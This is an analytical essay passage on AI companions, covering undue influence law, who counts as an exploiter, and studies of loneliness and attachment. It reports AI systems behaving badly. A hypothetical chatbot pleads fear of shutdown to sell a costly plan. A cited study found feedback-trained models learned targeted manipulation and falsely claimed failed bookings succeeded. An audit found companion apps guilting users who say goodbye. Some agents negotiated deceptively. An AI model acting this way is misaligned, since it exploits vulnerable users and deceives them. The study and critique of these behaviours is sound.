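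Sheehan takes a similar view and thinks Birks and Chin posed a false choice, since undue influence involves both a defect in one person's decision and something about the other person's part in it. The defect comes from "deferential trust", which means relying on another person's judgement instead of forming one's own. People who trust this way still act intentionally, but they leave out considerations they would normally weigh. Pritler might ordinarily have asked whether he could afford the gift, but with Osborn already bringing him meals and paying his bills, he may never have thought to ask.

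This account fits *Hammond* and *Allcard* better than a theory of pure wrongdoing does, and it would leave users of AI with less to prove. If undue influence requires wrongdoing, a user must show that the company did something like design its chatbot to exploit users' attachment. If deferential trust is enough, he must show only that he deferred to the chatbot's judgment on some matter and that the provider gained by it. But a user can be attached to a chatbot without deferring to it. The widower could love his evening conversations and still ignore everything the chatbot says about money. If he then pays too much because he is afraid of losing it, his case looks more like *Louth v Diprose* than *Allcard v Skinner*.

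### Undue inducement

Research ethics has a similar-sounding idea, undue inducement, which concerns offers rather than relationships. Suppose a company offers $5,000 to anyone who will test a new drug. Ethics committees worry that so much money might lead people to ignore the risks or hide a medical condition that should exclude them. The Belmont Report of 1979, which underlies much American research regulation, warned against such excessive rewards.

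Alan Wertheimer, who proposed the market test for fair prices, thought most of this worry was confused. A large payment gives people a reason to take part in a study, just as a high salary gives them a reason to take a job, and a high salary doesn't invalidate an employment contract. An offer undermines consent only if it distorts someone's judgement, so that they misjudge the risks or act against their settled values. Cutting the payment can also hurt poor volunteers, who then take the same risks for less money. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel added that an ethics committee should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks, so even a volunteer whose judgement is distorted by the money has not made a terrible choice.

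Wertheimer's objection seems right about money, and it applies to some extent to AI companions. A companion's comfort isn't an undue inducement just because a lonely person finds it very hard to refuse. Emanuel's point applies less well, because usually no committee has checked whether a companion's risks are reasonable before a grieving person signs up. A provider that wanted to rely on that point would need some equivalent review.

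### Why therapists may not accept a patient's agreement

Professional rules prohibit some relationships outright instead of judging consent case by case. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to have sex with current clients, and with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. Several American states make sex between therapist and patient a crime and don't accept the patient's consent as a defence, even if the patient is a competent adult who proposed it and still wants it years later.

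This is much stricter than the presumption of undue influence. A doctor who receives a large gift from a patient can try to prove that the patient decided freely, but a therapist can't offer that defence. Patients confide in the therapist and learn little in return, and therapy often produces intense feelings towards the therapist that would not have arisen elsewhere. These conditions might explain the stricter rule if they always made patients' consent invalid, but that is hard to believe, because among thousands of patients a few have surely made a clear-headed choice.

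A better explanation is that the rule restrains the therapist whether or not the patient's consent is valid. Therapists are poor judges of whether a patient who desires them is choosing freely, because they have an interest in the answer. Courts would find it hard to tell afterwards, and mistakes can do serious harm. The rule also takes little from patients, who can still have therapy and can have sex with other people. One of the judges in *Allcard* gave a similar account of undue influence, writing that the donor remained free to dispose of her property and that the law's restraint was "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient".

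Much of this also applies to AI companions, which invite one-sided disclosure and are sometimes designed to arouse strong feelings. But a rule that nobody can validly consent to using one would be a mistake, because it would deny the service to everyone, including the people it helps. The comparison better supports a rule against particular dealings within the relationship. For example, users would lose very little if companions could never ask them for money during an intimate conversation.

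### A large payment to a companion app

In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) consider how the legal doctrine of undue influence might apply to these products. They recognise that AI's expertise and personalisation can help people decide, but worry that AI may also unduly influence their choices. They point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI system isn't sentient and pursues purposes set by humans. This difference can make the doctrine difficult to apply.

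Suppose the widower is 70 and has $15,000 in savings. His wife always handled their finances, and after eight months he has begun asking the chatbot which bills to pay and what he can afford. One night it writes, in her style, that it is frightened of being switched off and that a "lifetime plan" would keep them together. He pays $9,000 for the plan within the hour, and a year later he wants his money back.

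He could first argue actual undue influence. The chatbot played on a fear it had no good reason to raise, since he was paying his $10 a month and nobody was about to switch it off. Some users of other companion chatbots have described similar possessive messages. He would have to convince a court that the message was improper pressure and caused the payment, but he wouldn't have to show that the plan was a bad deal.

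If that failed, he would turn to the presumption and have to prove trust. No court has added chatbots to the list that includes doctors and solicitors, so he would need evidence that he trusted this one. Lord Nicholls said that the degree of trust matters, rather than the type of relationship, and that dependence and vulnerability can also count. The conversations about bills would help a great deal, because they show him deferring to the chatbot's judgement about money. The provider would reply that it merely sold a clever product, and that even a bank doesn't normally have this kind of influence over its customers. That reply is weaker if it advertised the chatbot as someone to rely on. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate the kind of vulnerability that has always concerned fiduciary law, which requires people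 such as lawyers to act loyally in a client's interest. A court would also have to decide whether trust in the chatbot counts as trust in the company, a question that would be more familiar if the go-between were human.

The $9,000 payment needs explaining. It took 60% of his savings, and at $10 a month it would buy 75 years of service, so he would have to live to 145 to break even. People often spend large sums out of love, and the provider might compare the payment with spending on funerals and headstones. But love doesn't explain why he paid so much for something he already had.

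The provider would then have to show that he made a free and informed decision, and a record of his click would not be enough. It would matter whether anyone told him how the price compared with the monthly plan or what would happen if the company closed, and whether he had a few days to think away from the chatbot. An explanation from the chatbot would hardly be independent. Advice from his daughter or a financial adviser would help the provider, though *Thorne v Kennedy* shows that even excellent advice may not make a decision free when someone is afraid of losing a relationship.

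In *Allcard*, one reason for the presumption was that nobody could prove what had passed between the parties in private. A chatbot's conversations may be fully recorded. The provider can consult that record and see which messages persuaded other customers to buy, while the widower can see only his own conversations. This is a good reason to keep the burden of proof on the provider, even though it is now somewhat easier to prove what was said.

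If he won, the court would undo the purchase. He might not get back the full $9,000, because someone who asks for this remedy must usually treat the other side fairly too. In *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), the High Court of Australia made an allowance for the other party when it set aside a deed. A court might let the provider keep $10 for each month that he used the service. In Australia he could also claim unconscionable dealing, with his grief as the special disadvantage, but he would have to show that the company knew enough about it. He wrote about his grief throughout his messages, but perhaps no employee read them.

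On these facts he has a good case if the court attributes the chatbot's influence to the provider, but few users' cases will be this clear.

### Small payments, data and slow influence

Most users never pay $9,000 at once. If the provider had instead raised the widower's subscription from $10 to $38 a month, he would have paid an extra $1,680 over five years, but no single payment would have called for explanation. Lord Nicholls thought it would be ridiculous to presume undue influence whenever a client agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees, and $38 a month is less than many people pay for television.

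A court could add the payments together. In *Bridgewater v Leahy*, the High Court treated several land dealings and a deed forgiving a debt as one improvident transaction. But those were parts of a single plan, while a subscription renews each month without any plan by the user, and often without a decision. Even if the court did add them up, $1,680 would barely pay for a first meeting with some lawyers, so a provider could take that much from each of a million users and seldom face a claim.

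The doctrine is even harder to apply when users give data instead of money. Courts decide whether a transaction is suspicious by asking whether ordinary motives explain it, and hundreds of millions of people now tell chatbots private things for no payment. As a practice becomes more common, it seems to need less explanation, whether or not it is fair. The usual remedy also suits data poorly, because a court can order the return of a house, and perhaps the deletion of a chat history, but a company can't easily remove what a model has already learned from those chats. Bigwood and colleagues note that Australian legislation on unconscionable conduct adds damages, injunctions and civil penalties. These remedies would be more useful for data.

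Courts examine what led someone to intend a particular transaction, but an AI companion may have its main effect long before it sells anything. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that the ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may give these systems more influence over what the user does. After a year of such adaptation, the widower might buy the lifetime plan without any prompting, apparently just because he wants to keep something he loves. *Allcard* helps him somewhat, because the court was willing to look behind the gifts to the training and vows that had shaped Miss Allcard's devotion. However, she could point to definite rules she had promised to follow. The widower would have to show that thousands of friendly messages had gradually changed what he wanted, and *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* notes how little research there is on the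 long-term effects of companion AI.

Like Miss Allcard, he could also lose his claim by waiting too long to sue. He is unlikely to sue the chatbot's provider while he remains attached to the chatbot, and he would have to do so without undue delay once the attachment ends.

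## Who does the exploiting, the AI system or the company behind it?

The company gained $9,000 when its chatbot sold the widower a lifetime plan, while the chatbot itself gained nothing. But perhaps nobody at the company had written the message about being switched off, or even read it. If an exploiter must both profit and know that the profit is wrongful, it might seem that nobody exploited him.

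### What an exploiter has to know

Ferguson thinks exploitation requires more than an unfair gain, because unfair gains are everywhere. In *Are we all exploiters?* (2020), he gives the example of his bus fare. A return ticket always costs $5, but the trip is worth more to him on days when the weather is bad or he has a class to teach. If fairness means a particular division of the surplus, most of these trips are unfair either to him or to the bus company. But neither side can tell who is getting too much, so it would be odd to blame either.

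This is why his theory requires more than unfair gain. The exploiter must also believe that the gain wrongs the other party, or be at fault for not realising that it does.

Stricter conditions would excuse too many people. A company might open a shop in a new region for strategic reasons, foreseeing but not intending that it will pay the staff unfairly, and it is still to blame for the unfair wages. Ferguson also doesn't require knowledge, which usually means a belief that is both true and justified. Someone might charge $151 for an apple and think this unfair only because he has a silly theory about odd-numbered prices on Tuesdays. His belief is true but unjustified, and he is still blameworthy. The clause about fault covers slaveholders who sincerely believed in a hierarchy of races but should have known better.

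If the lifetime plan was unfair, the widower's provider meets the first condition, but the chatbot doesn't because it has no stake in the sale. The "rewards" used in training are only numbers that a program uses to adjust the model.

Whether the provider meets the second condition depends on what people there knew or should have known. A manager who read such messages, saw that they sold plans to bereaved customers and let them continue would almost certainly meet it. A company that never looked would probably meet it too because, as Ferguson points out, people who keep themselves ignorant are usually at fault for it. But a company that tested its chatbot carefully and found nothing wrong wouldn't be an exploiter on this account, even though it kept the $9,000. Ferguson accepts this sort of result but adds that the unfair gain is still a wrong, which would seem to give the company a duty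 to return the money once it learns what happened.

In a company, the relevant knowledge may also be scattered. One employee may know that the chatbot tells users it is frightened, and another that sales to widowers are rising, without either connecting the two. Ferguson notes that we can blame a group only if it acts as a single agent, which a social class, for example, rarely does. A company is a much better candidate for blame because it has a board, records and procedures for acting on what its staff find. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that American criminal courts already treat companies as single agents, either by adding together what several employees knew or by attributing one person's state of mind to the company.

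Ferguson's conditions may be too strict. Disrespect only weakly affected the ratings in the survey by Ferguson and colleagues. Someone can know that a deal is unfair without feeling disrespect, so this result doesn't directly test his second condition. But it suggests many people would call the $9,000 sale exploitative without asking what anyone at the company was thinking.

### How training can produce exploitative conduct

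Companies improve their chatbots partly by having people rate the replies, then training the model to give more replies like the highly rated ones. They have usually paid people to do the rating, but ordinary users do it for free when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and their clicks show what customers like. Some developers also train for engagement, such as how long people keep talking. Neither signal shows why a user was pleased or stayed, so a reply that comforts the widower can earn the same reward as one that frightens him into staying.

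In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and wrote about 128,000 opening situations for conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

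Some simulated users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Others tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised a political question. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

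At first every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic, so the researchers changed the therapy-style conversations to have only some users reward them, just 2% in one version. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

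Simple arithmetic explains why. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 approve only of honest advice.

| How the model replies | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Honest advice to everyone | 980 |
| Encouragement to everyone | 20 |
| Encouragement to the 20, honest advice to the rest | 1,000 |

Only the last policy pleases everyone, so training keeps pushing towards it as long as the model can tell the two groups apart. To the company, this looks like a rise in satisfaction from 98% to 100%. The researchers chose the 2% figure and didn't estimate how many real users are this vulnerable, but 2% of a service with a billion users would be 20 million people.

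The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training didn't help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the manipulative models, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

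This is an early result on small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and the researchers built them to reward bad behaviour. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

More recent experiments show how much AI agents can now work out for themselves. In 50 trials, Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a working server, then sabotaged the job with missing components, permission errors and similar faults. The agent never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. In their other experiment, two agents negotiating a software licence used deceptive tactics that nobody had programmed. Neither experiment involved vulnerable customers or training on their feedback. Still, these results and those of 2024 make it hard for a provider to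 claim that nobody could have expected a model to find manipulative ways to meet a commercial target.

### Instrument, negligence or market pressure?

The simplest answer is that the provider exploits the widower and the chatbot is its tool. *Exploitation and Joint Action* (Malmqvist and Szigeti, 2019) discusses people who act as proxies for someone else, perhaps because they are following orders or don't understand what they are part of. In such cases, the person behind the proxy is the exploiter. This clearly fits a company that instructs its chatbot to offer lifetime plans to users who seem afraid of losing it.

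It fits less well if the company asked only for more renewals and the system learned in training how to get them. Gervais and Nay would still trace the result to the company's intentions. If a company programs a chatbot to keep users talking, and the chatbot does so by playing on their emotional weaknesses, Gervais and Nay call the harm "the successful execution of the design goal". That seems to infer intention too quickly. A bar owner who pays staff a share of sales doesn't necessarily intend them to get an alcoholic customer drunk. But once the owner sees this happening and keeps the scheme because it is profitable, the case is like Ferguson's shop with the unfair wages, and lack of intention is no excuse.

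If nobody at the company noticed, negligence is the more natural charge. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging the people and organisations that use AI by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. On their view, a company can be liable for what an AI program does on its behalf, for training or supervising the program badly, or for offering it to others when the risk of harm is foreseeable. They also hold that replacing a human with an AI shouldn't reduce anyone's duty of care. If a human salesman had told the widower that his wife's voice was about to fall silent, the provider could hardly excuse itself by saying it had only asked him to sell more plans.

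Companies may reply that they couldn't have foreseen what the model would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. That seems right here, because a company that rewards its model for keeping customers can foresee that the model might play on their fear of leaving, even if nobody could have predicted the exact message.

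However, negligence law won't cover every unfair gain. A company could take all reasonable precautions and still profit from manipulation, as the failed remedies in the 2024 experiments suggest. Negligence law also mainly compensates people for harm. If the widower pays an unfair $38 a month for something worth $40 to him, he is still better off than with no deal, so he may have no injury to claim. A rule that made providers give up unfair gains would suit his case better.

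A provider might also blame the market. If its rivals all train their chatbots to hold attention, a company that refuses may lose its customers. This helps explain why the conduct spreads, and it is a good reason for rules that bind every company. But it doesn't show that the market is the exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a social system itself gains from the vulnerability it creates, whereas the provider did gain, because it still has the widower's $9,000.

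### Treating the model as if it had intentions

Some legal rules apply only to intentional conduct, and a company might try to escape them by pointing out that no human intended anything. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They argue that the law considers people's actual intentions largely to protect human freedoms that today's AI programs don't have, such as the freedom to speak without fear of punishment.

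Gervais and Nay treat intent in general as a legal tool for assigning responsibility, which needn't describe what goes on in a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Gervais and Nay would decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional by looking at how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain and how risky the setting is. The conduct of the widower's chatbot would probably count as intentional, since its design encourages a grieving man to trust it.

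They find support in a lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case go ahead. The court focused on the company's design choices and the foreseeable risk of emotional dependence, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. This early ruling didn't establish that the company was liable.

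Gervais and Nay reject the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they have no minds, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of it. In practice the two proposals are similar, since both leave people and companies responsible. Gervais and Nay also oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because this could shift blame away from the humans who control them.

Even if we attribute an intention to the model, this meets only half of Ferguson's requirement, because the model still gains nothing. It is also unclear which state of mind to attribute. Williams and colleagues had some of their models write hidden reasoning before replying, and in it the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Taken literally, this reasoning would make the model a sincere but mistaken helper. But written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply, and the researchers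 suspect that training had led the models to rationalise whatever earned approval.

### Others who share in the gain

The $9,000 may also benefit people who never dealt with the widower. Malmqvist and Szigeti use a story to distinguish between such beneficiaries. An elderly man hires a poor migrant woman to do housework for very low pay. In one version, his adult son receives some of the savings as a gift without knowing where they came from. In another, the son keeps demanding money and tells his father to cut costs, not caring how. In a third, the son lives at home, suggests hiring the woman, interprets for his father and enjoys the meals she cooks.

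Malmqvist and Szigeti think that only the son who lives at home exploits the woman alongside his father, because the two act together. Each intends the other's part in the arrangement, adjusts to what the other does and is open about it. The demanding son is to blame for encouraging the exploitation, but he has no shared plan to underpay her.

| What the son does | Counterpart in the widower's case | Responsibility |
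|---|---|---|
| Receives an unexpected gift | A free user whose service the lifetime plans help to fund | None for the exploitation, though arguably a duty to help put it right on finding out |
| Demands money, however his father gets it | An investor who insists on more revenue and ignores signs of where it comes from | To blame for contributing |
| Helps to arrange and run the deal | A marketing firm that helps to target bereaved users and takes a share of the sales | Joint exploiter |

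If another company developed the model behind the widower's chatbot, it is harder to say whether that developer is also an exploiter. Suppose the developer knows that the chatbot's provider uses the model to frighten lonely customers into paying, but keeps selling access. The developer is then like a gun-shop employee in Malmqvist and Szigeti's paper, who sells a gun while knowing pretty well that the customer plans to kill someone. The employee is to blame but doesn't share the killer's aim. If the developer helps tune the model to frighten customers into paying, it becomes a joint exploiter.

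This affects what each party owes the widower. A company that knowingly contributed to the exploitation may have to hand over what it gained. A joint exploiter should do that too, but it must also acknowledge that it took part in exploiting him.

### When the influence earns nothing

Some manipulation benefits nobody. A volunteer might release a free AI companion, trained on users' approval, that makes people feel guilty whenever they say good night. If the volunteer gains no money, data or anything else from this, it doesn't fit the usual definition of exploitation, though the software may still be manipulative and the volunteer may be negligent.

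Commercial cases are less clear, because longer conversations cost the provider money. The widower's original plan brought in $10 a month and cost $4 to run, for a profit of $6. Suppose that, from the start, his chatbot had made him feel guilty for leaving, and the extra conversation had raised the cost to $6. The monthly profit would then have been $4. If he would otherwise have cancelled after a year, the provider would have made $72 without the guilt, so it makes more with the guilt only if he stays for more than 18 months in total. If he would have stayed just as long anyway, manipulating him reduces the provider's profit.

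A loss doesn't always rule out exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes an unfair benefit is still an exploiter if unforeseen costs leave them worse off overall. The encyclopedia leaves open whether trying to profit is enough, as when a sweatshop owner works his staff ruthlessly to make goods that turn out to be worthless. So a provider that tried to keep the widower hooked but lost money on him might still have exploited him. If it neither gained nor tried to gain from the influence, it didn't exploit him, but he would still have a complaint about manipulation, because the guilt and lost sleep are just as bad for him when nobody profits from them.

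## Do AI companions take unfair advantage of attachment?

Some companion apps send guilt-inducing messages when people say goodbye. They also comfort many of their users, who would lose that benefit without the apps. But the benefit doesn't show that users get a fair deal, because a company can take unfair advantage of someone it helps.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

AI companions seem to reduce loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2023 experiment in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to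 the chatbot. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly because of a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included those people. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which was far weaker than today's models.

The same team then had people talk to a companion every day for a week, which reduced their loneliness throughout. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the benefit didn't build up from one session to the next, so it was closer to temporary relief than a cure. The review also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion fared better than students who didn't. But in a trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The peers had met briefly in person first, which may have helped.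 Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver a specific therapy than for general companions.

Results over longer periods are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were then using chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The link to well-being was weak. Each additional standard deviation of intensity (roughly the gap between a typical user and a fairly heavy one) went with well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to reduced contact with people, but that accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08, and the rest was not statistically significant. The second survey also measured all three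 at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to chatbots more.

Emotional dependence on an AI companion may matter more than using one. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. But among the users, the more emotionally dependent ones were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites research that links heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness and dependence over time. Neither pattern shows cause and effect. De Freitas considers a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab among the strongest studies of whether chatbots replace human company, but it had no comparison group that went without AI.

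### Companions that object to goodbyes

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

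In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, did this, so the share across all six apps was 31%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras. This fits the idea that pursuing revenue encourages manipulation, although one app isn't enough to prove it.

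No real users were leaving in these tests, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". The audit shows what the apps write to a newcomer after a short chat, and long-term users may see something different. For three of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and some of those may have been clingy by design. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports that a search for "boyfriend" on Character.AI found characters described as aggressive and possessive. Someone who chooses such a character has partly asked for clingy behavior. Replika gives each user a single companion, advertised as one "who cares", so the choice of character can't explain why it objected to 31% of goodbyes.

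De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave whenever they liked. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

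| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

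People sent an average of 3.4 extra messages after the hint, more than 14 times the average after a plain farewell. The paper's claim that such replies raise engagement up to 14-fold comes from this comparison. The effect was small in absolute terms, since people stayed only about 80 seconds longer.

Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, because people stayed to protest or correct the chatbot. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, including one who told the pleading chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many were polite about it.

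The pleading and the arm-grabbing caused the most backlash, making readers more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say the company deserved to be sued. The hint caused no significant backlash, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that paid attention only to complaints and cancellations would therefore learn to stop the pleading and keep the hints, which held people longest.

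None of this required attachment. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People's ratings of their curiosity accounted for only six or seven of the extra seconds, so much of the effect remains unexplained. Guilt had no measurable effect in the 2025 experiment, perhaps because few people come to care about a chatbot in 15 minutes. De Freitas suspects that pleading is more powerful with long-term users, because it appeals both to their urge to care for someone in distress and to their need for comfort. That is plausible, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who worried about how the companion would go on without them.

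### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking behavior while changing as little else as possible.

Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a list that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, professing emotions, claiming life experiences and showing an interest in the user. Adding it to the internal state of the model Llama-3.1-70B made the replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder. Users can sometimes override a model's written instructions through conversation, but they can't easily undo this kind of change that way. The researchers used five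 settings from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale, so ordinary chatbots were already somewhat warm.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The trial randomized which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier chats. It didn't randomize who had one conversation and who had a month of them, so comparisons between those two groups are less reliable.

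| Measure (0–100) | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
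| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |

Participants liked moderately warm versions of the chatbot most and became most attached to them, while the warmest version put some people off. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation.

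The warm versions put people in a better mood right after a chat, though this effect faded too. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection), and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. The averages could still hide gains for very lonely people, and participants chatted for only a few minutes a day, much less than some companion users do.

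### Wanting a service more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also followed each person's feelings over the month. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell. The researchers treat this as a sign of dependence because it resembles addictions in which people keep craving something that no longer gives them much pleasure. Warmth accounted for only part of the pattern. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one raised the share who showed it by roughly four percentage points, and combining a warm version with personal conversations raised it by about nine.

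This matters to consent because people normally choose things they expect to enjoy or benefit from, so a renewed subscription is some evidence that a product is good for them. It is much weaker evidence when someone wants a product more than they like it. Suppose the retired teacher enjoys her companion enormously in the first month and only mildly a year later, but has come to dread losing it. Her monthly payments look the same in the provider's accounts, but she now makes them largely to avoid distress rather than for pleasure. The provider helped produce that distress, so her wish to continue is partly an induced preference.

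A user's consent isn't invalid just because she comes to enjoy the companion less, any more than a smoker's consent to buy cigarettes is invalid because he enjoys them less than he used to. The bigger problem is that she signed up when the companion was most appealing. She couldn't tell from the first week how she would feel in the fourth, but a provider with thousands of earlier customers could. If its data showed that many of them grew more attached to the product but less happy with it, she would have a strong claim to be told that before she signed up.

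Timing also affects how freely she can choose. In the trial, sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attachment that hardly affects someone's choices on an ordinary evening may affect them strongly once the provider mentions that the service could end.

Companies that train models on people's immediate preferences will tend to miss all this. Kirk and colleagues point out that ratings from single conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. Participants gradually came to like the colder versions more.

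### When a company changes the companion

In February 2023, Replika's users found out how much control the company had over their relationships with their AI companions. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

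*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, the company let existing users have their old companions back.

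The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users said how they would feel if Replika and various other things ceased to exist. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a pet. Both surveys recruited people from fan communities, so the respondents were enthusiasts rather than typical users.

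People usually have weaker feelings for general-purpose chatbots than for companion apps. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, some users mourned the old model, but De Freitas reports that users reacted to Replika's change with more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. ChatGPT users also ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. With both products, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express distress and to long for the old version.

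Replika's company removed the feature under pressure from a regulator, and the change upset its paying customers, so it wasn't exploiting anyone. But the episode shows that a company can cause grief by changing how a companion behaves, even for a defensible reason. A company that made such a change to sell the old companion back would have great leverage over its users.

### "Cruel companionship" and the case for users' choices

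Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, blame the business itself. They borrow from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" for an attachment to something that promises happiness but hinders it. In their view, AI companion companies can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve, because a dependent user is worth more to them.

Muldoon and Parke describe three ways AI companions take unfair advantage of attachment. Constant affirmation makes the app harder to leave. The company can change the companion's personality or add new fees at will, while only the user can get hurt. And easy conversation with a chatbot can replace human relationships and weaken the skills they require. Their examples include Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and survivors of childhood trauma, and about 800 app reviews that complained of unwanted sexual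 content.

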